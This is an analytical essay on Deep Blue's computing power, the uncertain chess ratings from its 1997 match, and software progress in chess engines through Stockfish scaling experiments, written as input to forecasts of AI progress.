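The chip evaluated positions in two stages. A fast evaluation took one clock cycle and covered the large, simple terms, such as the value of each piece on its square. A slow evaluation scanned the board one file at a time, took 11 cycles, and covered features such as king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces. If the fast result was already far above or below the value that mattered to the search, the chip skipped the slow evaluation. At realistic search depths, only about 15% of positions needed the slow evaluation. The average position took about ten cycles of 40 to 50 nanoseconds each, so the chip processed 2 to 2.5 million positions per second.

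The sustained speed was only a fifth of the ceiling because the processors could not keep 480 chips busy. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) reports that a chip needed about a millisecond for a four-ply search, during which the processor handled results and started other searches. To keep 16 chips busy, a processor would have to start a new search about every 60 microseconds. The processors ran at 120 MHz, according to the supercomputer ranking TOP500 (*SP P2SC 120 MHz*), so each had about 7,500 clock cycles per assignment. It also had to run its own part of the search.

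Alpha-beta pruning is also hard to divide among chips. The value of the first move determines how much of the remaining search the engine can skip, so a chip that starts early on another move may search positions that a one-processor search would have skipped. These positions still count towards the 200 million per second, so the useful speed was probably lower. In 1995 the team had planned for 1,024 chips, an efficiency of 30% and an effective speed of a billion positions per second. Hsu thought more work on the software could have made the 1997 machine two to four times as fast, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge.

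### From positions to instructions

Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what one of Deep Blue's chips did for each position. At one billion positions per second, this comes to 40 trillion instructions per second (TIPS), but the machine that played Kasparov searched 200 million positions per second, which comes to 8 TIPS.

The figure of 40,000 instructions per position is doubtful as an average. Hsu gives it as a maximum but then multiplies by it as if every position needed that many, although 85% of positions skipped the slow evaluation. His slides for a chip design conference, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, give a more cautious estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 per position, or 25 to 100 billion instructions per second for each chip. In 1995 Hsu and colleagues had assumed only 2,000 to 3,000 per position.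 The chip grew from about 1 million transistors to 1.5 million in between, but the two articles list almost the same evaluation terms. Most of the increase must come from a different view of how efficient the equivalent software could be.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, put Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, or 3 trillion instructions per second (TIPS). Later discussions cite his estimate as 1 to 3 TIPS. If he started from the usual figure of 200 million chess positions searched per second, that range works out to 5,000 to 15,000 instructions per position.

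| Source of the estimate | Instructions per position | TIPS at 200 million positions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, 1995 | 2,000–3,000 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Moravec, as usually cited | 5,000–15,000 (implied) | 1–3 |
| Hsu, conference slides | 10,000–40,000 | 2–8 |
| Hsu, 1999 | up to 40,000 | up to 8 |

Moravec and Hsu therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Using the speed Deep Blue actually reached lowers the estimate from 40 TIPS to 8. Counting each position as equivalent to fewer instructions lowers it further, to 3 or 1, and Moravec's 3 TIPS is within the range on Hsu's slides.

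All these figures estimate the computing power needed to imitate the chips. Playing as well as they did might have taken less. Commercial programs of the time did far less work on each position. Hsu mentions that the fastest one, on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro, searched at about 7% to 14% of the speed of a single chip, or 140,000 to 350,000 positions per second. This works out to roughly 500 to 1,300 clock cycles per position. Even at two or three instructions per cycle, the program used only a small fraction of 40,000 instructions per position.

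Estimates that leave out Deep Blue's chess chips are much lower. Moravec put its general-purpose power at a thousand MIPS, or 0.001 TIPS. TOP500 lists the host computer at 11.38 billion floating-point operations per second, which ranked it 259th in the world in June 1997 and 388th by November. That figure excludes the chips, and so nearly everything that made Deep Blue good at chess.

Moravec used his estimate of Deep Blue's computing power to support his estimate for the human brain. He had estimated the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, based on the size of the retina and the computing needed to do its work. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of that, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. With Hsu's figure of 8 TIPS for Deep Blue, the efficiency would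 have to be about one twelfth, and with 0.5 TIPS it would have to be one two-hundredth. Neither is obviously less plausible than one thirtieth.

### The effect on a forecast

Suppose a forecaster has a general-purpose computer that executes 0.8 TIPS and wants to know when general-purpose computers will match Deep Blue. As in the earlier examples, the table assumes that hardware speed doubles every 18 months and that software either doesn't improve or improves tenfold per decade.

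| Deep Blue's computing power | Increase needed | Years, hardware alone | Years, with software gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 TIPS | 10x | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 TIPS | 3.75x | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 TIPS | 1.25x | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 TIPS | none | 0 | 0 |

With 8 TIPS as the reference, the forecaster gets exactly the tenfold requirement of the working example. With 1 TIPS, the requirement almost disappears and the forecast date moves four and a half years earlier. The software assumption moves the date by at most 1.7 years, so a forecaster who studies software progress carefully but copies Deep Blue's TIPS from the nearest source is neglecting the larger uncertainty.

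### Where Deep Blue was efficient and where it was wasteful

In the abstract of their main technical account of Deep Blue, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credit the victory to the single-chip search engine and the parallel system, but also to search extensions, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. The last three are not matters of raw speed, and an instruction count is a poor measure of how well the team designed them.

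Some of the design used computing power very efficiently. Like almost every engine since the 1970s, Deep Blue used quiescence search, which continues past the nominal depth through captures and other forcing moves until the position is calm. Hsu cites an early test in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one that searched four plies deeper without it. Searching four plies deeper takes up to a thousand times as much computation, while quiescence search takes two to four times as much, so the software gain was roughly 250- to 500-fold, at least for the shallow searches of that period. Deep Blue's software also extended the search along forcing lines to about 40 plies, while the ordinary search reached about 12.

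The ordinary search was inefficient by later standards. It examined nearly all legal moves, including absurd ones, and Hsu estimates that in a 12-ply search of this type, 60% to 90% of the positions are out of balance by more than a pawn. The 1997 chip could prune some irrelevant moves, but only in the last few plies before quiescence search. Searching 36 billion positions to reach 12 plies implies a branching factor of about 7.6, counting the positions in extensions and quiescence search. At the branching factor of 2 that later heuristics made possible, the same number of positions would reach 35 plies. The two depths aren't directly comparable, but much of Deep Blue's computing power went into lines that a later engine would have dropped.

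Deep Blue's chips used a 0.6-micron process, which was already behind the state of the art, and Hsu had not optimised them for speed. He thought a chip with a new design on a 0.35-micron process could search 30 million positions per second. At that speed, seven chips would have had a higher peak speed than Deep Blue sustained with 480.

It is harder to judge whether the elaborate evaluation was worthwhile. Early in 1997 a hardware bug slowed a single chip to about the speed of the commercial programs. The chip still won all ten games against two of them, and over 40 games, some with more chips, the score was 38 to 2. By the Elo formula this is a lead of more than 500 points. Hsu dismissed the figure as a measure of real strength because the chips had repeatedly exploited the same few positional weaknesses. The games do show that two engines can examine the same number of positions and play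 at very different levels, which is one more reason not to treat Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second as a requirement for other programs.

### What the match shows about strength

Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. Hsu took Kasparov's rating as 2815 and calculated a performance of about 2875 for Deep Blue, but added that six games were too few to take the number seriously. If the games were a random sample, the standard error of the score is about 14 percentage points, and the 95% range for Deep Blue's expected score is 31% to 86%, or from 140 rating points below Kasparov to 310 above. The method is crude for so few games, but the width of the range is realistic. At 60 points per doubling of computing power, this 450-point range corresponds to a factor of about 180 in computing power, so the match result adds more uncertainty than all the conversions into instructions.

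The games do little to narrow this. Schaeffer and Plaat report that Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, and that he missed at least one win in the fourth. Deep Blue missed a draw in the first. With those three results corrected, the match would have ended 3–3. But a player's mistakes also reflect his strength, and Schaeffer and Plaat still consider the second game a magnificent one by Deep Blue, despite the flaw. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on its most admired move, five times the normal allotment, after its search found that its original choice was worse than it had first appeared.

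The sixth game decided the match, but it is weak evidence of anything because it was practically over in the opening. Kasparov went wrong on his seventh move and resigned after 19. Schaeffer and Plaat think he accidentally played two familiar moves in the wrong order, while Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* says he chose the move knowing it could provoke a strong sacrifice.

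The 1996 match lowers the estimate. An earlier Deep Blue, about half as fast, lost to Kasparov 4–2, a performance 120 Elo points below his. The change from 120 points below him to 58 above in 1997 is much larger than doubling the speed should produce. Better chess knowledge probably helped, because the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked on the machine full-time since August 1996, but the matches had so few games that chance could explain the whole difference.

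Rating a player by moves instead of results gives a larger sample, but six games are still too few for a precise rating. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, uses a strong engine to evaluate a player's moves, then converts the average loss in value into a rating with a model fitted to games by players of known strength. A game contains about 30 useful decisions, so six games supply about 180. For 296 moves that Kasparov played in the 1984 world championship, the method gave a rating of 2487, with a cautious 95% range of 2157 to 2817. A rating of Deep Blue from six games would be even less certain. JBNielsen, a forum user, tried something similar with the engine Rybka 4 in *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches*. He rated Deep Blue 52 points above Kasparov in the 1996 match, which Deep Blue lost, and advised readers not to take the experiment too seriously.

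In test games, Deep Blue Jr., a version that ran on a single workstation, scored better than three to one against the project's grandmasters, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s. Hsu estimated its rating at above 2700. If it had 16 chips and kept half of them busy, it ran at about a tenth of the full machine's speed. The increase from its rating to the full machine's 2875 would then be a real example of the tenfold requirement, with each doubling of speed adding at most about 50 points. But the number of busy chips is a guess, and the 2875 rating is based on the same six games.

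The estimate also depends on how well Kasparov could prepare. In 1995 Hsu and colleagues estimated that Deep Thought had been about 350 rating points weaker than Kasparov, and added 200 because he had studied all its games. By their usual rule of 200 points per ply, they needed to search three plies deeper, which required at least 150 million positions per second. In the same article they considered it conceivable that a single card of eight chips, with a raw speed of 24 to 40 million, could equal an unprepared Kasparov. The allowance for preparation, worth one ply, accounts for the difference. The machine that won in 1997 searched 200 million, close to the higher estimate, but Kasparov may have been closer to the unprepared opponent, because the team had worked in secret and he knew little about the new machine.

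### 1997 or 2006

AI Impacts counts 49 years from beginner to superhuman level using the rating criterion, which puts superhuman play in 2006. The span is 40 years using the match criterion, which puts it in 1997.

Some of the nine years between the two dates reflect the difference between an expensive special-purpose machine and a desktop program, and would remain even if everyone agreed on what "superhuman" means. The 1997 version of Deep Blue played only six games, all against Kasparov, so it could never have earned a place on a rating list, however strong it was. The Swedish list covers programs that its testers can run on ordinary computers.

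Match conditions can shift such dates just as far. A computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a game with five minutes per player, and first did so in a regulation game 11 years later. A match also gives a human time to learn. In 1984 David Levy beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0, although Hsu considered the two about equal in strength. In 1996 Kasparov was level with Deep Blue after four games, then won the last two.

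The safer date for when machines became clearly stronger than any human is 2006, despite doubts about how the Swedish list lines up with human ratings. A forecast of when a machine could first defeat the champion in a match should use 1997. Pairing Deep Blue's computing power with the 2006 date is a mistake, because nobody ever tested Deep Blue against the standard of being clearly stronger than any human.

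### Deep Blue as a reference point

Deep Blue is most reliable as an upper bound on the computing power needed for superhuman chess. It won a match against the best human player by searching 200 million positions per second for about three minutes a move. The team could have managed with less, since finishing the software would have made the machine two to four times more efficient, and it didn't use most of the later pruning methods. A forecaster can use this bound to estimate the latest plausible date for superhuman chess, but Deep Blue supplies no lower bound from which to estimate the earliest date.

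Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov does not establish a precise rating. The program also changed during the match, because the team adjusted the weights of its evaluation function between games. "Deep Blue level" is best read as "roughly as strong as Kasparov in 1997", give or take at least 100 rating points.

The most defensible estimate of the general-purpose computing power needed to imitate Deep Blue's chips is 2 to 8 TIPS. This uncertainty carries over into any measurement of software progress that starts from Deep Blue. If a later program plays equally well on 0.1 TIPS, the software gain is 80-fold if Deep Blue counts as 8 TIPS, 20-fold if it counts as 2, and 10-fold if it counts as 1, Moravec's lowest figure.

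## Champion-level play on ordinary computers, 2002 to 2009

The commercial chess programs of the early 1990s ran on single ordinary processors, and strong grandmasters still beat them easily. Müller and Schaeffer (2018), in *Man Versus Machine*, track their progress at the Harvard Cup, where programs played American grandmasters with 25 minutes per side. The programs scored 25% in 1991 and 35% in 1995, the event's last year. The 1995 score corresponds to a rating about 110 points below the grandmasters, and Kasparov was rated more than 200 points above most of those grandmasters. In 2002, a commercial program drew a match with the world champion.

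### The results

| Program | Computer | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fritz, 2002 | Server with eight processors | 2.6 million positions per second | 4–4 against Kramnik |
| Deep Junior, 2003 | Multiprocessor server | 0.015 TIPS | 3–3 against Kasparov |
| Deep Fritz, 2006 | PC with two dual-core processors | About 8 million positions per second | 4–2 against Kramnik |
| Pocket Fritz 4, 2009 | Mobile phone | Under 20,000 positions per second | 9½ out of 10 in a tournament |

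Deep Fritz was a version of the commercial program Fritz that could use several processors at once. In October 2002 it played Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov two years earlier. It searched at about 1.3% of Deep Blue's speed. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, Kramnik recalls starting with two wins and two draws. He then blundered a piece in the fifth game. In the sixth, he sacrificed material while a point ahead in the match and lost.

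Kasparov drew a match with Deep Junior in early 2003 and another, 2–2, with Deep Fritz later that year. *Amending Moore's Law for Embedded Applications* (Anderson, 2004), a set of conference slides, describes Deep Junior as 10,000 lines of C++ on a server that executed 15 billion instructions per second, or 0.015 TIPS. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) points out that both programs ran on servers anyone could buy.

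Together, the three drawn matches are better evidence of playing strength than Deep Blue's single match win in 1997. The programs scored 9 points in 18 games, which, with a rough allowance for sampling error, puts them within about 110 rating points of their opponents. This estimate treats the two programs as one player and their two opponents as another, but its range is still much narrower than the 450 points left open by the 1997 match.

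The 2006 match was closer than it looks from the 4–2 score, which corresponds to a lead of 120 rating points. In the second game, Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move in a position he could have drawn. A draw would have made the final score 3½–2½, the same margin as Deep Blue's win. Kramnik thinks a human could still occasionally beat a top program at that time, but that this became impossible within two or three years.

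ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) describes the 2009 Mercosur Cup as one of the few remaining tournaments that allowed a computer to compete. Pocket Fritz 4 won nine games and drew one there, and according to La Nación's *Pocket Fritz 4 imbatible para los humanos* it finished three points ahead of the next players. It ran the engine Hiarcs 13 on an HTC Touch HD, a phone with a 528 MHz processor.

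HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009*, a page by the engine's makers, gives a performance rating of 2938 and notes that this is above Kasparov's peak. The comparison is too flattering. By the Elo formula, a 95% score puts a player 511 points above the average opponent, so the opponents must have averaged about 2427. Another published figure, 2898, probably comes from FIDE's conversion table, which allows 470 points for the same score. A performance rating is also very sensitive to single games when the score is nearly perfect. If one of the nine wins had been a draw, the rating would have been about 2810.

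The previous year's event gives a lower estimate. Pocket Fritz 3 won it with 8 points out of 10 against a field whose average rating was 2410, as SonofPearl reports in *Pocket Fritz 3 Wins 'Human' Chess Tourney*, which works out to a performance rating of about 2650. The new version was probably stronger, but a gain of nearly 290 points in one year is hard to believe, and much of it was probably chance. The phone was clearly better than the grandmasters and international masters it met. It may have been as strong as the world champion, but it never played anyone at that level.

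### How the programs managed with fewer positions

In 2002, Deep Fritz could search about 470 million positions in three minutes, compared with Deep Blue's 36 billion. A small saving at each ply can offset much of this 77-fold difference, because the savings multiply over the whole search. Deep Blue's 12-ply search implied a branching factor of about 7.6. A program with a branching factor of 5.3 reaches the same depth with 470 million positions. The phone, which could search 3.6 million positions in three minutes, could reach 12 plies if its branching factor was 3.5.

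Much of the reduction in computation came from null-move pruning. Suppose White has won a knight, it is White's turn, and the engine has eight plies left to search. Before examining White's moves, the engine lets White pass and searches Black's replies to a depth of five plies. If White is still clearly ahead after passing, a real move would almost certainly keep the lead too, so the engine stops searching the position. With a branching factor of 6, this test takes about 1/216 of the work of the full search. The test applies very often, since most positions in a search like Deep Blue's are out of balance by more than a pawn.

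The test fails in zugzwang, where a player would rather pass because every available move makes their position worse. Zugzwang is common in endgames, so programs usually switch the test off when few pieces remain.

Late move reductions, which spread among the leading programs in the mid-2000s, save computation by having the engine search less promising moves a ply or two less deeply. If one of these moves scores better than expected, the engine searches it again to full depth. This rarely happens when the engine sorts the moves well.

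Pruning was only part of the improvement. Müller and Schaeffer report that the commercial programmers refined their rules for searching some lines more deeply and others less, but they consider chess knowledge central to the work. The programmers analysed each type of endgame separately, added patterns for common middlegame features, and chose openings to suit their program's style. Better knowledge can help a program pick a better move from a search of the same depth, so counting the positions searched misses part of the gain from software.

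### Hsu's champion on a PC

In his 1998 slides, Hsu had considered whether a PC could play like the world champion, but he meant a PC hosting special circuits that would do nearly all the chess computation. He thought that one of Deep Blue's chips already played at the level of a strong grandmaster, and possibly better. If one faster chip was not enough to beat Kasparov, he expected that "a small array of chips plugged into a PC could be sufficient".

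This was a cautious forecast in engineering terms. Anderson judges that a desktop Deep Blue with state-of-the-art chips was feasible by 2001, but nobody built one. IBM had shut down the project after the match, and Kasparov recalls that other chess computing projects lost their sponsors too. A PC did reach champion level, but through better programs on standard processors. A forecast based on Hsu's remarks would have been roughly right about the date but wrong about where the progress would come from.

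### Kurzweil's forecast of 2002

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about technological trends, credited Deep Fritz's draw with Kramnik to better pruning, since the program had much less computing power than Deep Blue. He forecast that programs like Deep Fritz would match Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second within six years, and that ordinary PCs would routinely beat all humans before the end of the decade.

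The hardware part of the forecast requires a 77-fold increase in speed, or 6.3 doublings. To achieve this in six years, speed would have to double every 11½ months. At the customary 18 months per doubling, it would have taken 9.4 years. Anderson estimated that improvement had slowed from that pace, which is fourfold every three years, to between twofold and threefold. At those rates, it would have taken 12 to 19 years.

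Deep Fritz's speed gives a rough check on Kurzweil's forecast. It rose from 2.6 million positions per second in 2002 to about 8 million in 2006, a factor of three in four years. At the same rate, it would have reached about 14 million in 2008, one fourteenth of what Kurzweil predicted. This rate slightly understates hardware progress, because the 2002 computer was a larger server than the 2006 PC. But Kurzweil's forecast was about PCs, and a 2002 PC would have been even further from the predicted speed.

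The forecast is less explicit about software. Kurzweil saw how much programs had improved since Deep Blue, but his conclusion doesn't depend on further improvement. According to *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), people at about the time of the forecast expected each doubling of speed to add 50 rating points. At that rate, a 77-fold speedup would add 313 points to a program already level with the champion, enough to score about 86%. The speedup that Deep Fritz was on course for by 2008 would have added only about 120 points, giving an expected score of 67%.

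So if the programs had stopped improving in 2002, the top humans would still have been winning the occasional game at the end of the decade. Kramnik says they had no chance left by about 2010. Kasparov puts the turning point earlier, writing that matches between humans and computers held little interest after 2004. After a program on a standard PC won a 2005 tournament in Buenos Aires, ChessBase claimed in *Shredder 9.0 wins the Copa Mercosur* that such a program would win any regular chess tournament. ChessBase sells chess programs, and the field was far below championship level, but the later opinions of both former champions agree with the claim.

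Kurzweil was therefore right about the result but far off about the hardware, and better programs made up the difference. His forecast also had a large margin for error, because a program that starts out as strong as the champion needs only a few more doublings of computing power to be clearly stronger.

The slides that describe Deep Junior's server also contain a more modest forecast based on hardware alone. Anderson calculated that a handheld device built from off-the-shelf parts available in late 2003 could match the server's computing power, weighing 0.6 kg and running on 22 AA batteries, and that a successor with a third of the size and power consumption would be possible in about 2008. Pocket Fritz 4 appeared a year later, but on a phone with far less computing power than Anderson had assumed. At one instruction per clock cycle, the phone's processor ran at about 0.0005 TIPS, roughly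 a thirtieth of the server's speed. Nobody tested whether the phone played as well as Deep Junior, so it is unclear how much of that thirtyfold difference is a software gain.

### The claim of a hundredfold improvement

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used Kasparov's drawn match with Deep Junior to estimate software progress. They wrote that Deep Blue played at Kasparov's level in 1997 with about 1.5 trillion instructions per second, and that Deep Junior did the same in 2003 with much less. They concluded that chess algorithms had become 100 times as efficient in six years.

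A draft of their text gave Deep Junior's computing power as 0.15 TIPS. A reader pointed out that this was inconsistent with the ratio of 100, because 1.5 divided by 0.15 is 10. The ratio was correct, but the draft had misplaced a decimal point. The source gives 15 billion instructions per second, which is 0.015 TIPS, and the published version uses this figure.

The mistake would have mattered to anyone who recalculated the ratio from the draft. A hundredfold gain in six years is a factor of 2.15 a year, while a tenfold gain over the same period is a factor of 1.47 a year. If hardware doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold compute gap closes in 5.6 years at the higher rate and 8.2 years at the lower. A tenfold gap closes in 1.9 and 2.7 years, respectively.

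The figures come from a 2004 manuscript by Mark Richards and Gary Shaw, two signal-processing engineers. They took Moravec's estimate for Deep Blue as a range of 1 to 3 TIPS and chose 1.5 for convenience, because it is exactly 100 times the speed of Deep Junior's server. Any ratio from 67 to 200 would have fit that range equally well.

The two engineers were arguing for more research on algorithms. A conference abstract from the same year, Shaw and Richards's *Sustaining the Exponential Growth of Embedded Digital Signal Processing Capability*, lists computer chess among its examples of progress in algorithms but gives no figures for chess. It reports that solving certain equations in physics became about 300,000 times faster over 40 years, or roughly 23 times per decade. A hundredfold gain in six years would be more than 2,000 times per decade if it continued. Shaw and Richards write that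 hardware improves predictably, while faster algorithms are discovered in sudden jumps at unpredictable times. If chess programs improve in the same way, a rate measured over six years does not reliably predict the rate over the next six.

### Why the ratio is a weak measure of software gain

The largest uncertainty in the hundredfold figure is Deep Blue's speed in equivalent instructions. The most defensible range, 2 to 8 TIPS, gives a ratio between 130 and 530. At the 2004 conference for which Shaw and Richards wrote their abstract, Anderson listed Deep Blue at 40 trillion operations per second, almost 2,700 times the same server's speed. He concluded that the contributions of hardware and algorithms may be hard to separate even with all the necessary data.

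The ratio is also valid only if Deep Blue and Deep Junior were equally strong, which the matches are too short to establish. Deep Blue's score against Kasparov corresponds to a 58-point rating advantage, while Deep Junior drew with him. If those results reflect their true strengths, Deep Junior was slightly weaker, and at 50 points per doubling the software gain falls from 100-fold to about 45-fold. With sampling error in both six-game matches included, the 95% range runs from practically no gain to about 1,500-fold. The true uncertainty is wider, because the calculation holds the 1.5 TIPS figure fixed and assumes that Kasparov was equally strong in both matches.

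Kasparov's preparation was also very different in 1997 and 2003. In *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Simon and Seirawan, 1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan wrote that Kasparov was poorly prepared and did not understand Deep Blue's weaknesses. Deep Blue had played no public games between its two matches with Kasparov, while Deep Junior and Deep Fritz belonged to families of commercial programs that an opponent could study at home. The Deep Blue team had once valued preparation at 200 rating points. If Kasparov had that advantage in 2003 but not in 1997, equal scores against him would mean that Deep Junior was 200 points stronger than Deep Blue, and the software gain would be 16 times larger.

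Kramnik reached a similar view of Deep Blue by studying its moves. While preparing for his first match with Deep Fritz, he went through the 1997 games with Fritz running on a laptop. In positions that required deep calculation, Fritz chose Deep Blue's move nine times out of ten, and in positional decisions it usually chose a slightly better one. Kramnik was surprised that Kasparov had lost. His test was informal, and Fritz may have had more time for each move than Deep Blue had in the match. But if Fritz on a laptop could equal Deep Blue, the 2003 server was more powerful than necessary, and the ratio understates the gain.

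Using positions per second instead of instructions avoids the conversion but introduces another problem, because programs do different amounts of work on each position. If the 2002 server was as fast as the one Anderson describes, Deep Fritz used at most about 5,800 instructions per position. Hiarcs examined so few positions that the phone's processor had more than 26,000 clock cycles for each one. The phone was therefore at least 130 times slower than Deep Fritz in positions per second, but only about 30 times slower in instructions per second. Deep Blue's chips did work equivalent to as many as 40,000 instructions per position, so comparing positions per second understates how much less computing power the later programs used than Deep Blue.

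Even an exact ratio would not measure six years of software progress, because Deep Blue was not the most efficient program of 1997. Its special circuits performed an elaborate evaluation in almost no extra time, and its designers had little reason to reduce the number of positions it searched. Commercial programmers worked with slow processors and had been finding ways to execute fewer instructions and search fewer positions for years. Part of the hundredfold difference therefore already existed in 1997 between Deep Blue and commercial programs. Matches between commercial programs from 1997 and 2003 on the same computer could show how much of it arose between those years.

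## Running new engines on old computers and old engines on new ones

Deep Blue and Deep Junior differed in too many ways for the ratio between them to measure software progress. A cleaner method is to run two engines from different decades on computers from both periods and measure how much computing power each needs to equal the other. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed this experiment in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who ran it convincingly.

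### Christiano's two matches

Christiano attributes progress in chess engines to better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Adaptation matters because programmers write for the machines they have. A search rule that uses more computation than it saves in a search of 10,000 positions may be worthwhile in a search of ten million, so a programmer in 2020 would keep a rule that a programmer in 1990 would have thrown out.

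In the first match, the old engine uses all of the old computer's power, and the experimenter reduces the new engine's share of that power until the two play equally well. In the second match, the new engine runs on the new computer, and the experimenter increases the old engine's computing power until it plays as well as the new one. In Christiano's invented example, the new engine needs 1% of the old computer's power to match the old engine, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the new computer's power to match the new engine.

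Both answers are values of the same function. Let N_old(R) and N_new(R) be the two engines' compute requirements for playing at rating R. The software gain at that rating is

S(R) = N_old(R) / N_new(R)

The first match measures S at the rating the old engine originally had, and the second measures it at the new engine's present rating. If the new engine did everything 100 times as efficiently, both matches would give 100. In the example they give 100 and 10,000, and the extra factor of 100 measures adaptation to bigger computers.

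Christiano warns that the first match understates progress if programmers stopped trying to improve play on slow machines. He expects the usual estimates of software progress to fall between the two answers, depending on the computer used for the test.

He also asked for three controls. The new engine should have no more memory than the old computer. A third engine should serve as a reference, in case the result between the two reflects their particular matchup rather than their general strength. Neither side should use opening books or endgame tables that took more computing power to produce than the old engine's programmers had available.

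### Stockfish 8 on slower and slower computers

Hippke, who wrote *Measuring hardware overhang*, had already run much of the first match in 2019. He played about 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slower copies of it and a series of older engines. After Christiano's proposal, he published *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), a revised version with more complete figures.

The revision starts from Stockfish 8's published rating of 3302 on the CCRL list, which bases its ratings on games between engines. That rating was for 15 minutes per 40 moves on an Athlon processor, where Stockfish 8 examined about 777,000 positions per second, or 17.5 million in the average 22.5 seconds per move. Hippke's computer was about ten times as fast and did the same work in 2.2 seconds. He played Stockfish 8 at that setting against a copy with half the time, then continued down the scale by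 repeatedly halving the time.

| Thousand nodes per move | Rating | Points lost by halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476 | 3302 | |
| 8,738 | 3288 | 14 |
| 4,369 | 3268 | 20 |
| 2,185 | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,092 | 3205 | 35 |
| 546 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8.5 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4.3 | 1903 | 335 |

The first four halvings lower the rating by 97 points in total, and the last one alone lowers it by 335. The general shape is believable, but the individual values are rough. Hippke gives 100 games for the match at the top, so the sampling error is several tens of points and the true loss there could be zero or 50. He used 1,000 games per match in the lower half, where the jumps from 53 to 175 and back to 86 are too large to be chance. If he limited these matches by the clock, the engine had about half a millisecond per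 move in the last one, and any small fixed delay would have distorted the result. The raw figures for his first version are much smoother, and the losses rise steadily from 28 to 309 points over the same range.

The gains at the top of Hippke's table are probably too small. In the Stockfish project's test, an eightfold increase in thinking time added 218 points. At a million positions per second, that test ran from roughly 1.6 million to 13 million positions per move, a range over which Hippke's table shows a gain of only about 70 points. One likely reason is that he used no opening book. Two copies of a strong engine that always start from the normal opening position will draw a large share of their games, which reduces the rating difference. The Stockfish project started its games from a collection of varied positions.

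### Diminishing returns to speed

Other engines show a similar decline. In *Doubling of time control*, successive doublings of Komodo 9.3's thinking time, from 10 seconds to 43 minutes per side, added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points. Each doubling let the engine search about 1.8 plies deeper, so each extra ply added about 80 points at the start and under 30 at the end. The tester Adam Hair found the same pattern by fixing Houdini 2's search depth. Increasing the depth from two plies to three added 256 points, while increasing it from 16 to 17 added 87.

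These engines were playing copies of themselves, which exaggerates the gains. Two measurements from *Elo points gain from doubling time*, a forum discussion that included Muller and Kaufman, reduce this problem. Kai Laskos played Komodo 5 at four speeds against Houdini 3 at a fixed speed, and three successive doublings gained 107, 93 and 81 points. Larry Kaufman, one of Komodo's developers, used the public rating lists. The 64-bit version of Komodo ran almost exactly twice as fast as the 32-bit version but was otherwise identical, so the rating difference between them was the value of one doubling. It averaged 90 points in fast games and 71 in games ten times as long. Laskos extrapolated his results to 40 moves in two hours and expected about 40 points per doubling, and a later fit in the same discussion gives 46.

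In the same thread, Don Dailey, Komodo's original programmer, blamed the decline mainly on draws. In his tests, engines drew 36% of games lasting a second or two and 65% of games with 30 seconds on the clock. He suspected that counting only decisive games would make the curve much flatter. If so, the decline would reflect how the rating system treats draws as much as any drop in what the engine gains from more search.

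Regan wrote in *The New Chess World Champion* that the accepted value of a doubling had fallen from 50 points to about 30 in the ten years to 2014. He also estimated that programs gained only 60% to 65% from each doubling of processor cores, so doubling the cores would be worth about 20 points.

Christiano asked whether such strong diminishing returns were inherent in chess or came from how programmers tune their engines. Hippke replied with data on Houdini 3, whose gain per doubling fell below 70 points only above 4 million positions per move, compared with about 1 million for Stockfish 8. So the shape of the curve depends partly on the engine. Hippke also pointed out that developers test each change in thousands of very fast games, because long games would take too much computing time, and this encourages changes that help in short searches.

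A low figure such as Regan's 30 points per doubling applies to engines rated above 3000 and would be wrong for a machine just below the human champion. In Hippke's table, Stockfish 8 reaches 2650 with about 29,000 positions per move and 2850 with 83,000, so it needs less than three times the computing power to gain 200 points at this level. At 60 points per doubling, the same gain would take ten times the computing power. Better software therefore lowers the computing power needed to reach a given rating and can also change how much more is needed to close a given rating gap.

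### When a home computer could have matched Kasparov

In his first post, Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary computer in 1994, when a 100 MHz 486 processor was on sale. He later revised the date to 1997. In both versions he put the hardware overhang at about ten years, because actual PC programs did not reach this level until about 2006.

The revised date does not follow from the revised table. Stockfish 8 needs to examine about 83,000 positions per move to play at 2850. That is about 3,700 positions per second at 22.5 seconds per move, or 460 per second at three minutes per move, the pace at which Kasparov played Deep Blue. Hippke collected measurements of Stockfish 8's speed on old processors, and combining them with his table gives approximate ratings.

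| Computer | Positions per second | Rating at 22.5 seconds a move | Rating at three minutes a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386, 33 MHz (1989) | 1,000 | 2550 | 3000 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz (1995) | 6,200 | 2980 | 3205 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz (1999) | 127,000 | 3250 | over 3300 |

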